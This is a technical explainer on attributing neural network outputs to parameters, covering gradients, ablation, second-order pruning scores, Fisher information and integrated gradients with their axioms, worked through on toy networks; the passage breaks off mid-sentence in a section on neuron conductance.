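# Attributing model outputs to parameters: Jacobians and integrated gradients

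## What does it mean to attribute an output to a parameter?

A neural network is a function of an input x, such as an image or a passage of text, and a set of parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed across inputs. An attribution is a score for how much of an output is due to one part of the model or its input. The best-known attribution methods score parts of the input, such as the pixels that led an image classifier to answer "boat", while parameter attribution scores parts of θ. Part of the interest in it is practical, since anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour by editing its parameters needs to know which ones to edit.

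### Networks, gradients and ablations

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a network as a sequence of layers of neurons. Each neuron typically computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, then applies a nonlinear function to the result. The multipliers in the sum are the weights. Most neurons also add a constant, the bias, and people often use "weight" for both because training adjusts both in the same way. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron's output on a given input is its activation. In a language model, the last layer produces one number, the logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities.

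The weights of all the layers in a network can be joined into one long vector. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, a 2025 paper on breaking networks into their working parts, starts from the idea that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, builds whatever the network can do into that vector, which makes it a natural place to look for those abilities. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) also write the network as f(x; θ), a function of its input x and the parameter vector θ, but note that the vector has no obvious division into parts. Individual weights are convenient units for attribution, but they may not be the units the network uses to compute its output.

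The gradient of a number with respect to the parameters is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each parameter. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the number changes when that parameter changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output towards the input. Training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss, a measure of the network's error, and then uses that gradient to lower the loss. Attribution uses the same method to compute the gradient of some other number.

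Ablation removes a part of the model, or replaces it with a reference value (the baseline), then runs the model again and measures the change in output. This tests an actual intervention instead of extrapolating from a slope, but it takes many runs. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), it takes one run per component, and a complete account of n components takes 2ⁿ runs because their effects may not simply add. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has only four layers but 67 million parameters, so ablating them one at a time would take 67 million runs for a single input. Backpropagation computes all 67 million derivatives in one backward pass, which is much of the reason gradient methods are appealing for weights.

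### One number to explain

A language model produces tens of thousands of logits at every step, each with its own gradient, so a parameter's score is a long vector if all of them are kept. *Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Though Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity* (Muriithi, Thapar and Berndt, 2026) defines a parameter's sensitivity this way, as the derivative of the full output at a given input. It then reduces the vector to a single number per parameter by taking the root mean square over outputs and inputs. This number measures how strongly the output responds to a change in the parameter, but not in which direction, so a parameter whose increase raises the right answer's logit can score the same as one whose increase lowers it.

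Studying a behaviour requires choosing a number to represent it, the behaviour measure B(x, θ). For subject-verb agreement after the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", a reasonable choice is B = (logit of "are") − (logit of "is"), which is positive when the model assigns the plural verb a higher probability. The gradient of B then has one signed entry per parameter. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) allows any differentiable scalar measurement of the trained model, such as its loss on one test question. Differentiability matters because some measures give almost no gradient information. For example, a zero-or-one score for whether the model's top answer is correct stays constant under nearly every small change to the weights, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

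Whether a weight counts as important depends on B, the output quantity being measured, so a claim of importance is incomplete unless it specifies B. For example, a weight that strongly affects the logit of "are" may have no effect on the difference between the logits of "are" and "is", if it raises both by the same amount. Arora and colleagues use the logit difference, but they note that it has no upper limit, so a fragment of a model can score far above 100 per cent of what the whole model achieves. They therefore also count how often the fragment gives the preferred token the higher logit, although this count misses any effect too small to change which token has the higher logit.

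### What can receive the credit

In research on language models, "attribution" often means finding a source that supports what the model wrote. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes this corroborative sense from contributive attribution, which identifies what influenced the output. Parameter attribution is contributive because a weight can help produce a claim but can't serve as evidence for it.

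Within the contributive sense, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the attribution of outputs to input features, to training data and to internal components, and argue that all three rely on much the same techniques. A component can be a neuron or an entire layer. It is useful here to split components into activations and parameters, which gives four kinds of thing an output can be attributed to. In the example of the keys, input attribution might pick out the word "keys", and training-data attribution might pick out sentences with plural subjects that the model saw during training. Activation attribution might pick out a neuron that responds to plural nouns. Parameter attribution would pick out the weights that make the neuron respond to them, or the weights that carry its response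 to the logit of "are".

Training-data attribution scores training examples, not parameters, but it is easy to mistake for parameter attribution because its usual methods use parameter gradients. They compute the gradient of the loss on a training example and on a test example, and score the training example by how similar the two gradients are. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) argues that this treats every parameter alike, when some groups of parameters carry much more of the signal than others. Even with weights that correct for this, the method still scores the training example.

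Unlike an activation, a weight has the same value on every input, but its contribution to the output can still vary. Bushnaq and colleagues describe two ways in which a weight can have no effect on a given input. The incoming activations may have no component in the direction that the weights read from, or the weight may feed a ReLU neuron that stays at zero. A weight's attribution therefore depends on x, and one has to decide whether to report it for a single input or as an average over many. If a weight raises B on half the inputs and lowers it on the other half, its average attribution can be zero.

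Activations and weights also differ in what they can be compared with. To test an activation, an experimenter can run the model on a second input, for instance "The key to the cabinet", and copy the activation from there. A weight is the same for every input, so its alternative value has to come from outside the run: zero, the random value from before training, or the value in another checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters from some point in training). Arora and colleagues swap activations between pairs of inputs, and swap weights between a fine-tuned model and its base model. A parameter attribution therefore always describes the trained parameters θ* relative to some baseline parameters θ0, even when nobody mentions the baseline.

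Changing a weight changes the model for every input, whereas copying in an activation alters only one run. Someone who deletes a weight to test its role in verb agreement may therefore also damage arithmetic, and won't know unless they check.

### Twelve out of six

A network with two weights is enough to show the main difficulty. Let

f(x) = v · ReLU(w · x), with x = 1, w = 2 and v = 3.

The hidden neuron receives 2 · 1 = 2, the ReLU passes it on, and the output is 3 · 2 = 6. We use the output as the behaviour measure. How much of the 6 is due to w, and how much to v?

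Set w to zero and the neuron receives 0, so the output is 0: deleting w removes 6. Put w back and set v to zero, and the output is again 0: deleting v also removes 6. The two ablation effects add up to 12, twice as much as there was to explain. Deleting both weights together removes 6, not 12. (On the input x = −1 the ReLU blocks the signal, the output is 0 from the start, and deleting either weight changes nothing, though w and v are the same numbers as before.)

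The arithmetic is correct because the weights multiply each other, so each is necessary for the whole output. Epidemiologists noticed the same kind of total long ago. *The causal pie model*, an article that applies Rothman's epidemiological scheme to biology, retells his example of the lights at home, which need a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source. If any of the five is removed, the light goes out, so each is 100 per cent responsible and the system contains "500% causality". *Educational note*, an article on types of causes, gives a medical example with the same structure as the two weights. Phenylketonuria, a disorder that impairs intellectual development, requires both certain genes and a diet high in phenylalanine.

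One can accept totals above 100 per cent, as Rothman did, or adopt a rule that makes the credit add up. One such rule is to delete the weights one after the other. If w is deleted first, it gets all 6 and v gets 0; if v is deleted first, the result is reversed. The total is right, but the split depends on an arbitrary order. Averaging over both orders gives 3 and 3. This is the Shapley value from game theory, which, as Zhang and colleagues explain, averages what a part adds to every possible subset of the others. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also give 3 and 3 here. But sharing the 6 in proportion to the size of the weights would give 2.4 and 3.6, which also add up to 6, and nothing in f rules out that split. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* instead credits whole combinations of causes, with weights that sum to exactly 100 per cent. Applied to the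 two-weight network, this method would assign all 6 to the pair {w, v} without dividing it between them.

A better rule would not remove the problem. If a score a for w and a score b for v predicted every ablation correctly, then a = 6, b = 6 and a + b = 6 would all have to hold, which is impossible. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a general result of this kind for input features. For five methods, including integrated gradients, they show that the scores match the effect of removing every possible subset of features only if the model behaves linearly. One number per feature is too little to describe how features interact, and the same is true of one number per weight.

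### Sensitivity, removal and share

People often disagree about whether an attribution is right because they want to know different things. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments, x₁ and x₂, that grow into a capital C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The next dollar should go into x₂, where it returns almost ten times as much. But if the investor put in $100,000 as x₁ and $1,000 as x₂, then $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from x₁ and only $10,000 from x₂, so x₁ ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because the first compares the return on an additional dollar and the second compares contributions to the total.

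The advice about the next dollar relies on local sensitivity, which a plain gradient measures. Montavon and colleagues point out that, for a network that detects cars, sensitivity shows what would make an image more or less a car, but not what makes it a car. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes in an appendix that the units also differ, since sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input and a contribution is in units of output. In a regression test in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), plain gradients consistently gave three inputs with linear effects scores of about one. These scores accurately reflected the slopes but didn't show how much each input contributed to a given prediction.

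The gradient may not predict the effect of removal, because removal is a large step and the slope may change along the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, but returning the input to its baseline reduces the output from 1 to 0.

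The third thing people ask for is each parameter's share of the total, and only this one needs a rule for dividing the total among the parameters. The shares are defined by completeness, which means they add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. One can therefore sum them over each layer and compare layers, much as Montavon and colleagues sum pixel scores over regions of an image.

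In a linear model such as the investment, removal effects and shares both equal the sensitivity times the amount put in. In the two-weight network, they differ. The sensitivities are 3 for w and 2 for v, the removal effects are 6 and 6, and the shares under an equal split are 3 and 3. Deleting w removes the whole output, so someone who used its share to predict the loss would underestimate the loss by half.

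## What does the gradient of a behaviour with respect to the weights tell us?

The sensitivities in the two-weight network, 3 for w and 2 for v, are partial derivatives of its output. A larger network has one such derivative for every parameter, and a researcher may want to follow several behaviour measures B₁, B₂, … at once. Together these derivatives form a table, the behaviour-to-weight Jacobian, with a row for each measure and a column for each parameter. The entry in row k and column i is

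J_ki(x) = ∂B_k(x, θ) / ∂θ_i, taken at θ = θ*.

With a single measure, the table has only one row, ∇B, which most of the literature calls the parameter gradient. Some works use the Jacobian of all the outputs, including *Mode Dynamics* (2026), which describes how networks learn. The two-weight network has one output, so its Jacobian is a single row: (3, 2) at x = 1, (6, 4) at x = 2, and (0, 0) at x = −1, where the ReLU outputs zero.

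### Computing the Jacobian

For each neuron j, backpropagation computes the derivative δ_j of B with respect to the neuron's weighted input sum. The derivative of B with respect to a weight that carries activation a_i into neuron j is then a_i · δ_j, which is zero if either factor is zero. For w, the incoming activation is x = 1 and δ is 3, because the neuron's sum is multiplied by v to give the output. For v, the incoming activation is 2 and δ is 1.

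One backward pass gives one row of the table, so a full Jacobian takes one pass per output. The method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* requires the full Jacobian, which is practical for the toy models in that paper, and the paper suggests that a randomised technique might reduce the number of passes to one. For a language model with 50,000 tokens and 67 million parameters, the table would have more than three trillion entries for every input. The first-order effect of one particular weight change u on all the outputs is the product J·u, which software can compute in one forward sweep without building the table.

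Memory is often a tighter limit than time. A gradient has one entry per parameter, so at 32 bits per number, a single gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 32 gigabytes. Training with Adam, a standard optimiser, requires storing four numbers per parameter: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. Collecting gradients requires only the first two. *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025), a paper on compressing language models, collects gradients from models of about 8 billion parameters while keeping about one number per parameter on the graphics processor. It stores the activations and backpropagated signals elsewhere and combines them later, which works because each weight's derivative is a product of the two.

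Keeping a separate gradient for each example multiplies the storage by the number of examples. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) reduces the storage by computing gradients only for the last layer and projecting them into fewer dimensions. Neither step suits parameter attribution very well, because a last-layer gradient contains no scores for earlier layers and a projected gradient no longer has one entry per weight.

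Training software normally returns only the combined gradient of a batch. *R&B* (2025) uses the product a_i · δ_j to recover the exact gradient of a linear layer for every example from one backward pass over the batch. When only the overall size of each example's gradient matters, as in privacy-preserving training that caps the influence of each example, it can be computed without forming the gradient. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) credits Goodfellow with first showing this for fully connected layers. With one activation vector per example, the size of the gradient is the product of the lengths of the vectors a and δ.

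### From a slope to an estimate of removal

The first-order Taylor expansion turns a gradient into an estimate of removal by assuming that the slope at θ* stays the same all the way to the baseline θ0:

B(x, θ0) ≈ B(x, θ*) + Σ_i ∂B/∂θ_i · (θ0_i − θ*_i).

Moving terms around, and writing Δ_i for θ*_i − θ0_i, gives

B(x, θ*) − B(x, θ0) ≈ Σ_i ∂B/∂θ_i · Δ_i.

Each parameter's score is its term in the sum, the gradient times the difference Δ_i. With a baseline of zero, Δ_i is the weight itself, so the score is gradient times weight. The same formula applies to activations. Arora and colleagues use it there as a baseline method, and a widely used version is called attribution patching.

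The score can also be derived by attaching a switch α_i to each weight, so that the weight's value is θ0_i + α_i · Δ_i. Setting α_i = 1 gives the trained value, and α_i = 0 gives the baseline value. Arora and colleagues use such switches to blend the weights of two checkpoints. By the chain rule, the derivative of B with respect to α_i at the trained setting is Δ_i · ∂B/∂θ_i, which is the gradient times the difference.

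In the two-weight network, gradient times weight gives 3 · 2 = 6 for w and 2 · 3 = 6 for v. These equal the ablation effects of the two weights, so they also add up to twice the output and fail completeness. The exact expansion shows where the extra 6 comes from. If w changes by p and v by q, and the ReLU stays open, the new output is

(2 + p)(3 + q) = 6 + 3p + 2q + pq.

Suppose that changing two weights by p and q changes the behaviour by 3p + 2q + pq. The gradient gives the terms 3p and 2q but omits pq. Deleting one weight leaves the other unchanged, so pq is zero and the gradient's estimate is exact. If the weights are 2 and 3, deleting both means p = −2 and q = −3. The gradient then predicts a fall of 12, but the actual fall is 6 because pq adds back 6.

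This overcounting gets worse with depth. In a plain ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number c multiplies the output by c. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 shows that gradient times weight, summed over that layer, equals the output. Since this holds for every layer, the scores across ten layers add up to ten times the output. Even for a single weight, the estimate can fail if the slope changes between the weight's current value and the baseline, as it does when a function saturates.

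*Mode Dynamics* applies the same expansion to a single training step instead of a deletion, and splits the step into several directions in parameter space. The split is exact for the parameters but only a first-order approximation for the output, and the estimated effects can reinforce or cancel each other. Gradient comparisons in training-data attribution use the same approximation. A small training step of size η on an example xₙ changes the parameters by −η∇L(xₙ), where L is the loss, so it changes the loss on a test example x_test by about −η∇L(x_test) · ∇L(xₙ). *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* describes a common simplification of TracIn that uses the dot product of these two gradients as its score.

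### Logits, probabilities and losses

All of this depends on B, and some reasonable choices of B give very different numbers. Suppose that the output of the two-weight network is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and that the model has no other tokens. A difference of 6 gives "are" a probability p of 0.9975. The gradient of log p is then

∇ log p = (1 − p) · ∇(logit difference) ≈ 0.0025 · (3, 2) ≈ (0.0074, 0.0049).

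If "are" is the correct answer, the usual training loss is −log p, and its gradient has the same entries with the opposite sign.

Gradient times weight now gives about 0.015 to each weight. Deleting either weight brings the logit difference to 0 and the probability to 0.5, so log p falls by 0.69, about 47 times the estimate. The estimate for the logit difference itself was exact.

In this two-token model, both measures rank w and v the same way on a single input, because the same factor, 1 − p, multiplies every entry. Averages over many inputs can rank them differently, because inputs on which the model is unsure influence the log-probability average most. A weight that matters mainly for confident predictions can then rank much lower.

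With a larger vocabulary, a weight that raises only the logit of "were" lowers the probability of "are" but leaves the logit difference between "are" and "is" unchanged. The logit difference is therefore better for studying the choice between those two words, and the log-probability is better for studying the whole prediction.

### When the gradient of the loss vanishes

Another reason the training loss is a poor choice of B is that, at a minimum of the average loss, its gradient is zero for every parameter. Gradient times difference then gives every weight a score of zero, including weights that are essential to the model's performance.

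Suppose we train the example's two-weight network to output 6 at x = 1 by reducing the loss E = ½(wv − 6)². At w = 2 and v = 3, the loss and its gradient are both zero, but deleting either weight raises the loss to 18. The gradient of the output there is still (3, 2). *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* notes that the parameters of large generative models typically aren't at a true optimum, so their loss gradients won't vanish exactly. But a small remaining gradient is still a poor predictor of what deleting a weight would do.

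Researchers ran into this problem in the late 1980s, when they wanted to make networks smaller. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky defined a neuron's relevance as the error without it minus the error with it. Measuring this directly would take a full pass through the training set for each neuron, so they gave every neuron a switch α and used −∂E/∂α at α = 1 as an estimate. They removed whole neurons and inputs, but noted that the procedure would also work with a switch on every connection. The estimate is then gradient times weight, with the error as the measure and the sign reversed.

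In one test, the correct answer depended only on input A, while inputs B and C were partly correlated with that answer. The trained weights largely followed the correlations. The relevance estimate was 0.46 for A and within 0.03 of zero for the other inputs, which matched the ranking found by actually removing inputs. The estimates did not indicate the size of the effect, since the relevance measured by removing A was 5.36.

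Mozer and Smolensky dealt with the vanishing gradient by training with the squared error but computing relevance with the absolute error. The slope of the squared error shrinks as the output approaches its target, whereas the slope of the absolute error doesn't. Their clearest evidence comes from a network in which one neuron handled a general rule covering 15 of 16 cases and another handled the single exception. Over 100 runs, the average relevance computed with the absolute error was 1.49 for the rule neuron and 0.17 for the exception neuron. With the squared error, the averages were 0.029 and 0.033, which ranked the exception neuron higher. The network learned the exception last, so that case still had the largest error and dominated the squared-error score.

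Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), kept the training error as the measure and went to the next term of the expansion. If the parameters u_i change by δu_i, the error changes by

δE = Σ_i g_i δu_i + ½ Σ_i h_ii (δu_i)² + ½ Σ_(i≠j) h_ij δu_i δu_j + higher-order terms,

where g_i is the gradient and h_ij are the second derivatives, which form the Hessian matrix. At a minimum the first sum is zero. They also dropped the third sum, because their network of about 2,600 parameters already had 6.5 million second derivatives, and they ignored the higher-order terms. Deleting parameter k means δu_k = −u_k, so the estimated increase in error, which they named its saliency, is

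s_k = h_kk u_k² / 2.

Computing the h_kk takes about as much work as computing a gradient. In the two-weight network with E as above, h_ww = v² = 9 and h_vv = w² = 4, so the saliencies are 9 · 4/2 = 18 and 4 · 9/2 = 18. Each equals the rise in loss from deleting that weight alone. Adding them still double counts, since they sum to 36 while deleting both weights raises the loss by 18.

The experiment in *Optimal Brain Damage* used a network with 2,578 free parameters that read handwritten digits from postal codes. Deleting the parameters with the lowest saliency first raised the error much less than deleting those smallest in magnitude first, and random deletion raised it too much to fit on the same plot. The sum of the saliencies predicted the rise in error well up to about 800 deletions, or 30 per cent of the parameters. After that, the predicted and actual errors diverged, which Le Cun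 and colleagues attributed to the terms they had dropped from their approximation.

They also used the scores to redesign an earlier network of 10,000 parameters, removing an entire layer. The mean squared error on the training set rose tenfold, but the network misclassified fewer test digits. A score that perfectly predicts the mean squared error may therefore fail to predict the behaviour that someone cares about.

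Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected to leaving out the cross terms. They report that pruning by weight size and Optimal Brain Damage both often remove the wrong weights, and that using all the second derivatives works significantly better. But adding terms doesn't always improve the estimate for a large change. For deleting both w and v, including the cross term raises the prediction from 36 to 72, further from the true value of 18, because the omitted higher-order terms are large for a step of this size.

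### Averages that cancel

A weight's average gradient can also be zero when the behaviour isn't at a minimum on any input, because opposite effects on different inputs cancel. If the gradient is +3 on half of the examples and −3 on the other half, the average is 0, but the average of the squares is 9, so the root mean square is 3.

Squared gradients have a long history in statistics. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, describe the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix as a frequent measure of parameter sensitivity. Its entry for parameter i is

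F_i = Σₙ E[ (∂ log p(ŷ | xₙ, θ) / ∂θ_i)² ],

where E is the average over answers ŷ drawn from the model's own predictions for the example xₙ. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, which is why *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) and most other applications compute only the diagonal. For 67 million parameters this reduces about 4.5 quadrillion numbers to 67 million.

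Many applications replace the sampled answers ŷ with the correct answers in the dataset. Li and colleagues call this the empirical Fisher and say that it's popular because it takes less computation. The two scores can differ greatly when the model is confident. In the two-token example, the Fisher score of w is 9 · p(1 − p), or about 0.022, because it includes the rare case in which the model answers "is" and the gradient is large. The empirical score uses only the correct answer, "are", and is 0.0074², or about 0.000055, which is roughly 400 times smaller. Neither score includes the size of the weight, so both measure sensitivity rather than the effect of deleting the weight.

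The order of squaring and averaging also matters. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients during training, but it averages the gradients over each batch before squaring them, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. Li and colleagues found that this running average performed about as well as the empirical Fisher across six settings covering five applications, including merging several models into one. This supports using it in those applications, but is only weak evidence that it scores individual weights accurately, because a merged model can work well even if many of its parameters have inaccurate scores.

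Root-mean-square scores, such as the sensitivity score of Muriithi and colleagues, are computed directly from the outputs rather than from the log-probability. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* uses one to score whole parameter components. These scores have no sign, so reporting the plain average as well is an easy way to tell a steady effect from one that alternates in sign.

### The same function with different weights

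Raw gradients, squared or not, have a problem that no choice of examples removes. Multiply w by 10 and divide v by 10. The hidden neuron's activation becomes ten times larger, the output weight becomes ten times smaller, and f is the same on every input. The scores at x = 1, with w first and v second, are:

| Score | w = 2, v = 3 | w = 20, v = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 2 and 3 | 20 and 0.3 |
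| Gradient of the output | 3 and 2 | 0.3 and 20 |
| Squared gradient | 9 and 4 | 0.09 and 400 |
| Gradient times weight | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Optimal Brain Damage saliency (target output 6) | 18 and 18 | 18 and 18 |

The gradient ranks w first in one version and v first in the other, although both versions give the same output for every input. The Fisher score has the same defect because it is a squared gradient. Gradient times weight is unaffected because the gradient shrinks by the same factor by which the weight grows. In the saliency, the second derivative shrinks by the square of that factor and the squared weight grows by the same amount. The raw gradient is still the right measure for someone who plans to move each weight by the same tiny amount, since such a step does have different effects in the two versions. But as a measure of how much a weight contributes to the behaviour,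 it depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

Gradient times difference has this advantage automatically only when the baseline is zero, because zero stays zero under any rescaling. With a baseline of w = 1 and v = 1, the original network has differences of 1 and 2 and scores of 3 and 4. If only the trained weights are rescaled, to 20 and 0.3, the differences become 19 and −0.7 and the scores become 5.7 and −14. Rescaling the baseline in the same way, to 10 and 0.1, restores the scores to 3 and 4. The comparison therefore makes sense only if the two sets of weights use matching scales, which is more plausible for two checkpoints from one training run than for two models that started from different random weights.

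## How do integrated gradients work, and how much depends on the baseline?

Integrated gradients began as a way to score a network's inputs while its parameters stay fixed at θ*. Write f(x) for B(x, θ*), and suppose that a small network with two inputs computes

f(a, b) = min(1, a + b).

At a = b = 1, the output is 1 and the sum a + b is well past the point where f levels off. Researchers call this flattening saturation. Both partial derivatives are zero, so gradient times difference gives neither input any credit. Ablating either input alone also gives it no credit, because the output stays at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1. Setting both to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. The individual ablation effects therefore add up to 0 for a total change of 1, because either input is sufficient on its own. In the two-weight network, where both weights were necessary, the effects added up to 12 for a total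 change of 6.

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give each input a score of 0.5. The method raises both inputs together from 0 to 1 and averages the slope for each input along the way. Each slope is 1 until a + b reaches 1, halfway along, and 0 after that, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance each input moved, which is 1, gives the score.

### The average slope along a straight line

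For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

IG_i(x, x′) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The number α is the position on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). The formula is the same as gradient times difference, except that it uses the average gradient along the line instead of the gradient at the input.

Completeness follows in two steps. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at position α. By the chain rule,

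g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into g(1) − g(0), which equals f(x) − f(x′), and the right side into the sum of the scores.

The proof of completeness relies on the fundamental theorem of calculus, which needs care in a network with ReLUs because f has no derivative at its kinks. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* assumed that it was enough for f to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that it isn't, since Cantor's staircase function is continuous and has slope zero almost everywhere, yet rises from 0 to 1. They proved completeness for functions with a limit on their steepness, which include common networks, provided that f is differentiable at almost every point of the path. This condition fails for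 max(a, b) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which runs along the kink a = b, so neither input's score exists.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m.

This takes m backward passes instead of one. The 2017 paper found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though it used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. It recommends comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) and using more steps if the two don't match. For min(1, a + b), 3 steps give a total of 0.67 instead of 1, 9 steps give 0.89 and 101 steps give 0.99. The check can still miss errors, since one feature's score may be too high by as much as another's is too low.

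### Axioms from cost sharing

The formula is older than deep learning. In a cost-sharing problem, several participants each demand some amount of a service, f is the total cost, and the question is how much each of them should pay. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1974: let all demands grow in proportion from zero, and charge each participant the average marginal cost along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan brought this method to neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They turned to axioms because they could find no experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from an unnatural test input. Their axioms are:

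| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature's score is not zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input have the same scores. |
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). |
| Linearity | The scores for c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ are c₁ times the scores for f₁ plus c₂ times the scores for f₂. |
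| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output has a score of zero. |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their scores are equal. |

Plain gradients violate sensitivity because of saturation. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit back through the network layer by layer using their own rules, violate implementation invariance. The 2017 paper shows two networks that compute the same function but get different scores under each method.

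Integrated gradients satisfy all six axioms, but so do other methods. A path method adds up gradient times step along any chosen path from the baseline to the input, and the same proof of completeness applies. The 2017 paper cited a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman for the claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. It then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

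Both claims are wrong as stated. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) observed that Friedman's theorem applies to costs that never fall when demand rises and to shares that are never negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so scores must be allowed to be negative, which admits paths that the theorem excludes. For example, let f = a·b and go from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A path that raises a and then b gives 0 to a and 1 to b. If the path then goes once around the square, lowering a, lowering b, and raising a and b again, it gives −1 to a and 2 to b. The total is still 1 and the four axioms still hold, but a has a negative score even though raising it never lowers f.

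Lundstrom and colleagues corrected the claim by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score is negative if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. The Shapley value is one of these methods because it averages over the paths that change one feature at a time.

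The symmetry claim fails because the axiom applies only when two features have equal baseline values and equal input values. Lerma and Lucas constructed a rule that uses a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. They called the example artificial and saw no reason to give up straight lines. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, ruled out such examples by also requiring that scores not depend on units, so that a temperature gets the same score in Fahrenheit as in Celsius. Every path must then be a stretched copy of the path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1), which symmetry requires to be straight.

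This singles out integrated gradients among methods that use one path, but it doesn't exclude averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value. To exclude those too, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer other sets of axioms, each of which includes a more debatable one. One of these is proportionality, which says that if f depends only on the sum of the inputs, the scores from a zero baseline are proportional to the inputs. With a = 3 and b = 1 in min(1, a + b), integrated gradients give 0.75 and 0.25, while the Shapley value gives 0.5 to each. Proportional scores make sense if a and b are dollars in one fund, but less sense if they are two pieces of evidence, either of which would have been enough on its own.

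Products raise the same issue. For f = a¹⁰⁰ · b at a = b = 2, integrated gradients from zero attribute 100/101 of the output to a, because 100 of the 101 factors are a. The Shapley value again splits the output equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the integrated gradients result more equitable, but they doubt that a single best method exists and treat each extra axiom as describing where integrated gradients are suitable.

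### Changing coordinates, and whether completeness matters

Researchers who apply the method to hidden layers have another argument for the straight line. A layer's activations form a vector, which can be described in many coordinate systems. For example, two activations z₁ and z₂ can be described by their sum s = z₁ + z₂ and their difference d = z₂ − z₁. If the activations go from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the difference is zero at both ends, so it seems wrong to give it any credit.

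On the straight line, d stays at zero, so its score is zero for every f. No other path guarantees this if neither activation reverses direction. For example, let f = −s · d². Integrating by parts shows that d's score on a path is ∫ d² ds. Since s keeps rising, this score is positive on every path that leaves the line. It is 2/3 if the activations change one at a time, in either order, so averaging the two orders also gives 2/3. Averaging over any other set of paths that leave the line also gives a positive score, because there are no negative scores to cancel the positive ones.

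The argument is persuasive if the layer has no natural coordinates. It is weaker for a layer of ReLU neurons, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neurons more natural coordinates than s and d.

A more basic objection is that completeness isn't worth having. Integrated gradients include slopes close to the baseline, where the network is processing an input other than the one being explained. On this view, those slopes are irrelevant, and no sensible rule makes the credits add up to a fixed total, whether for neurons or for people who make a decision together. Defenders of the method reply, somewhat tentatively, that without a fixed total the scores have no scale and hardly count as attributions.

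Completeness means that the scores add up to a difference in outputs. This is useful to someone who wants to divide that difference into shares, but not to someone who plans to remove an input. Some ways of summarising the scores also lose this property, such as taking their root mean square over many inputs.

### Hidden units and conductance

To score hidden units, one can treat a layer's activations as the inputs to the rest of the network and draw a straight line from a baseline activation vector to the actual one. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed a different method, conductance, which keeps the straight line in the input and measures how much of the credit flows through each hidden unit. If h_j is the activation of unit j, its conductance is

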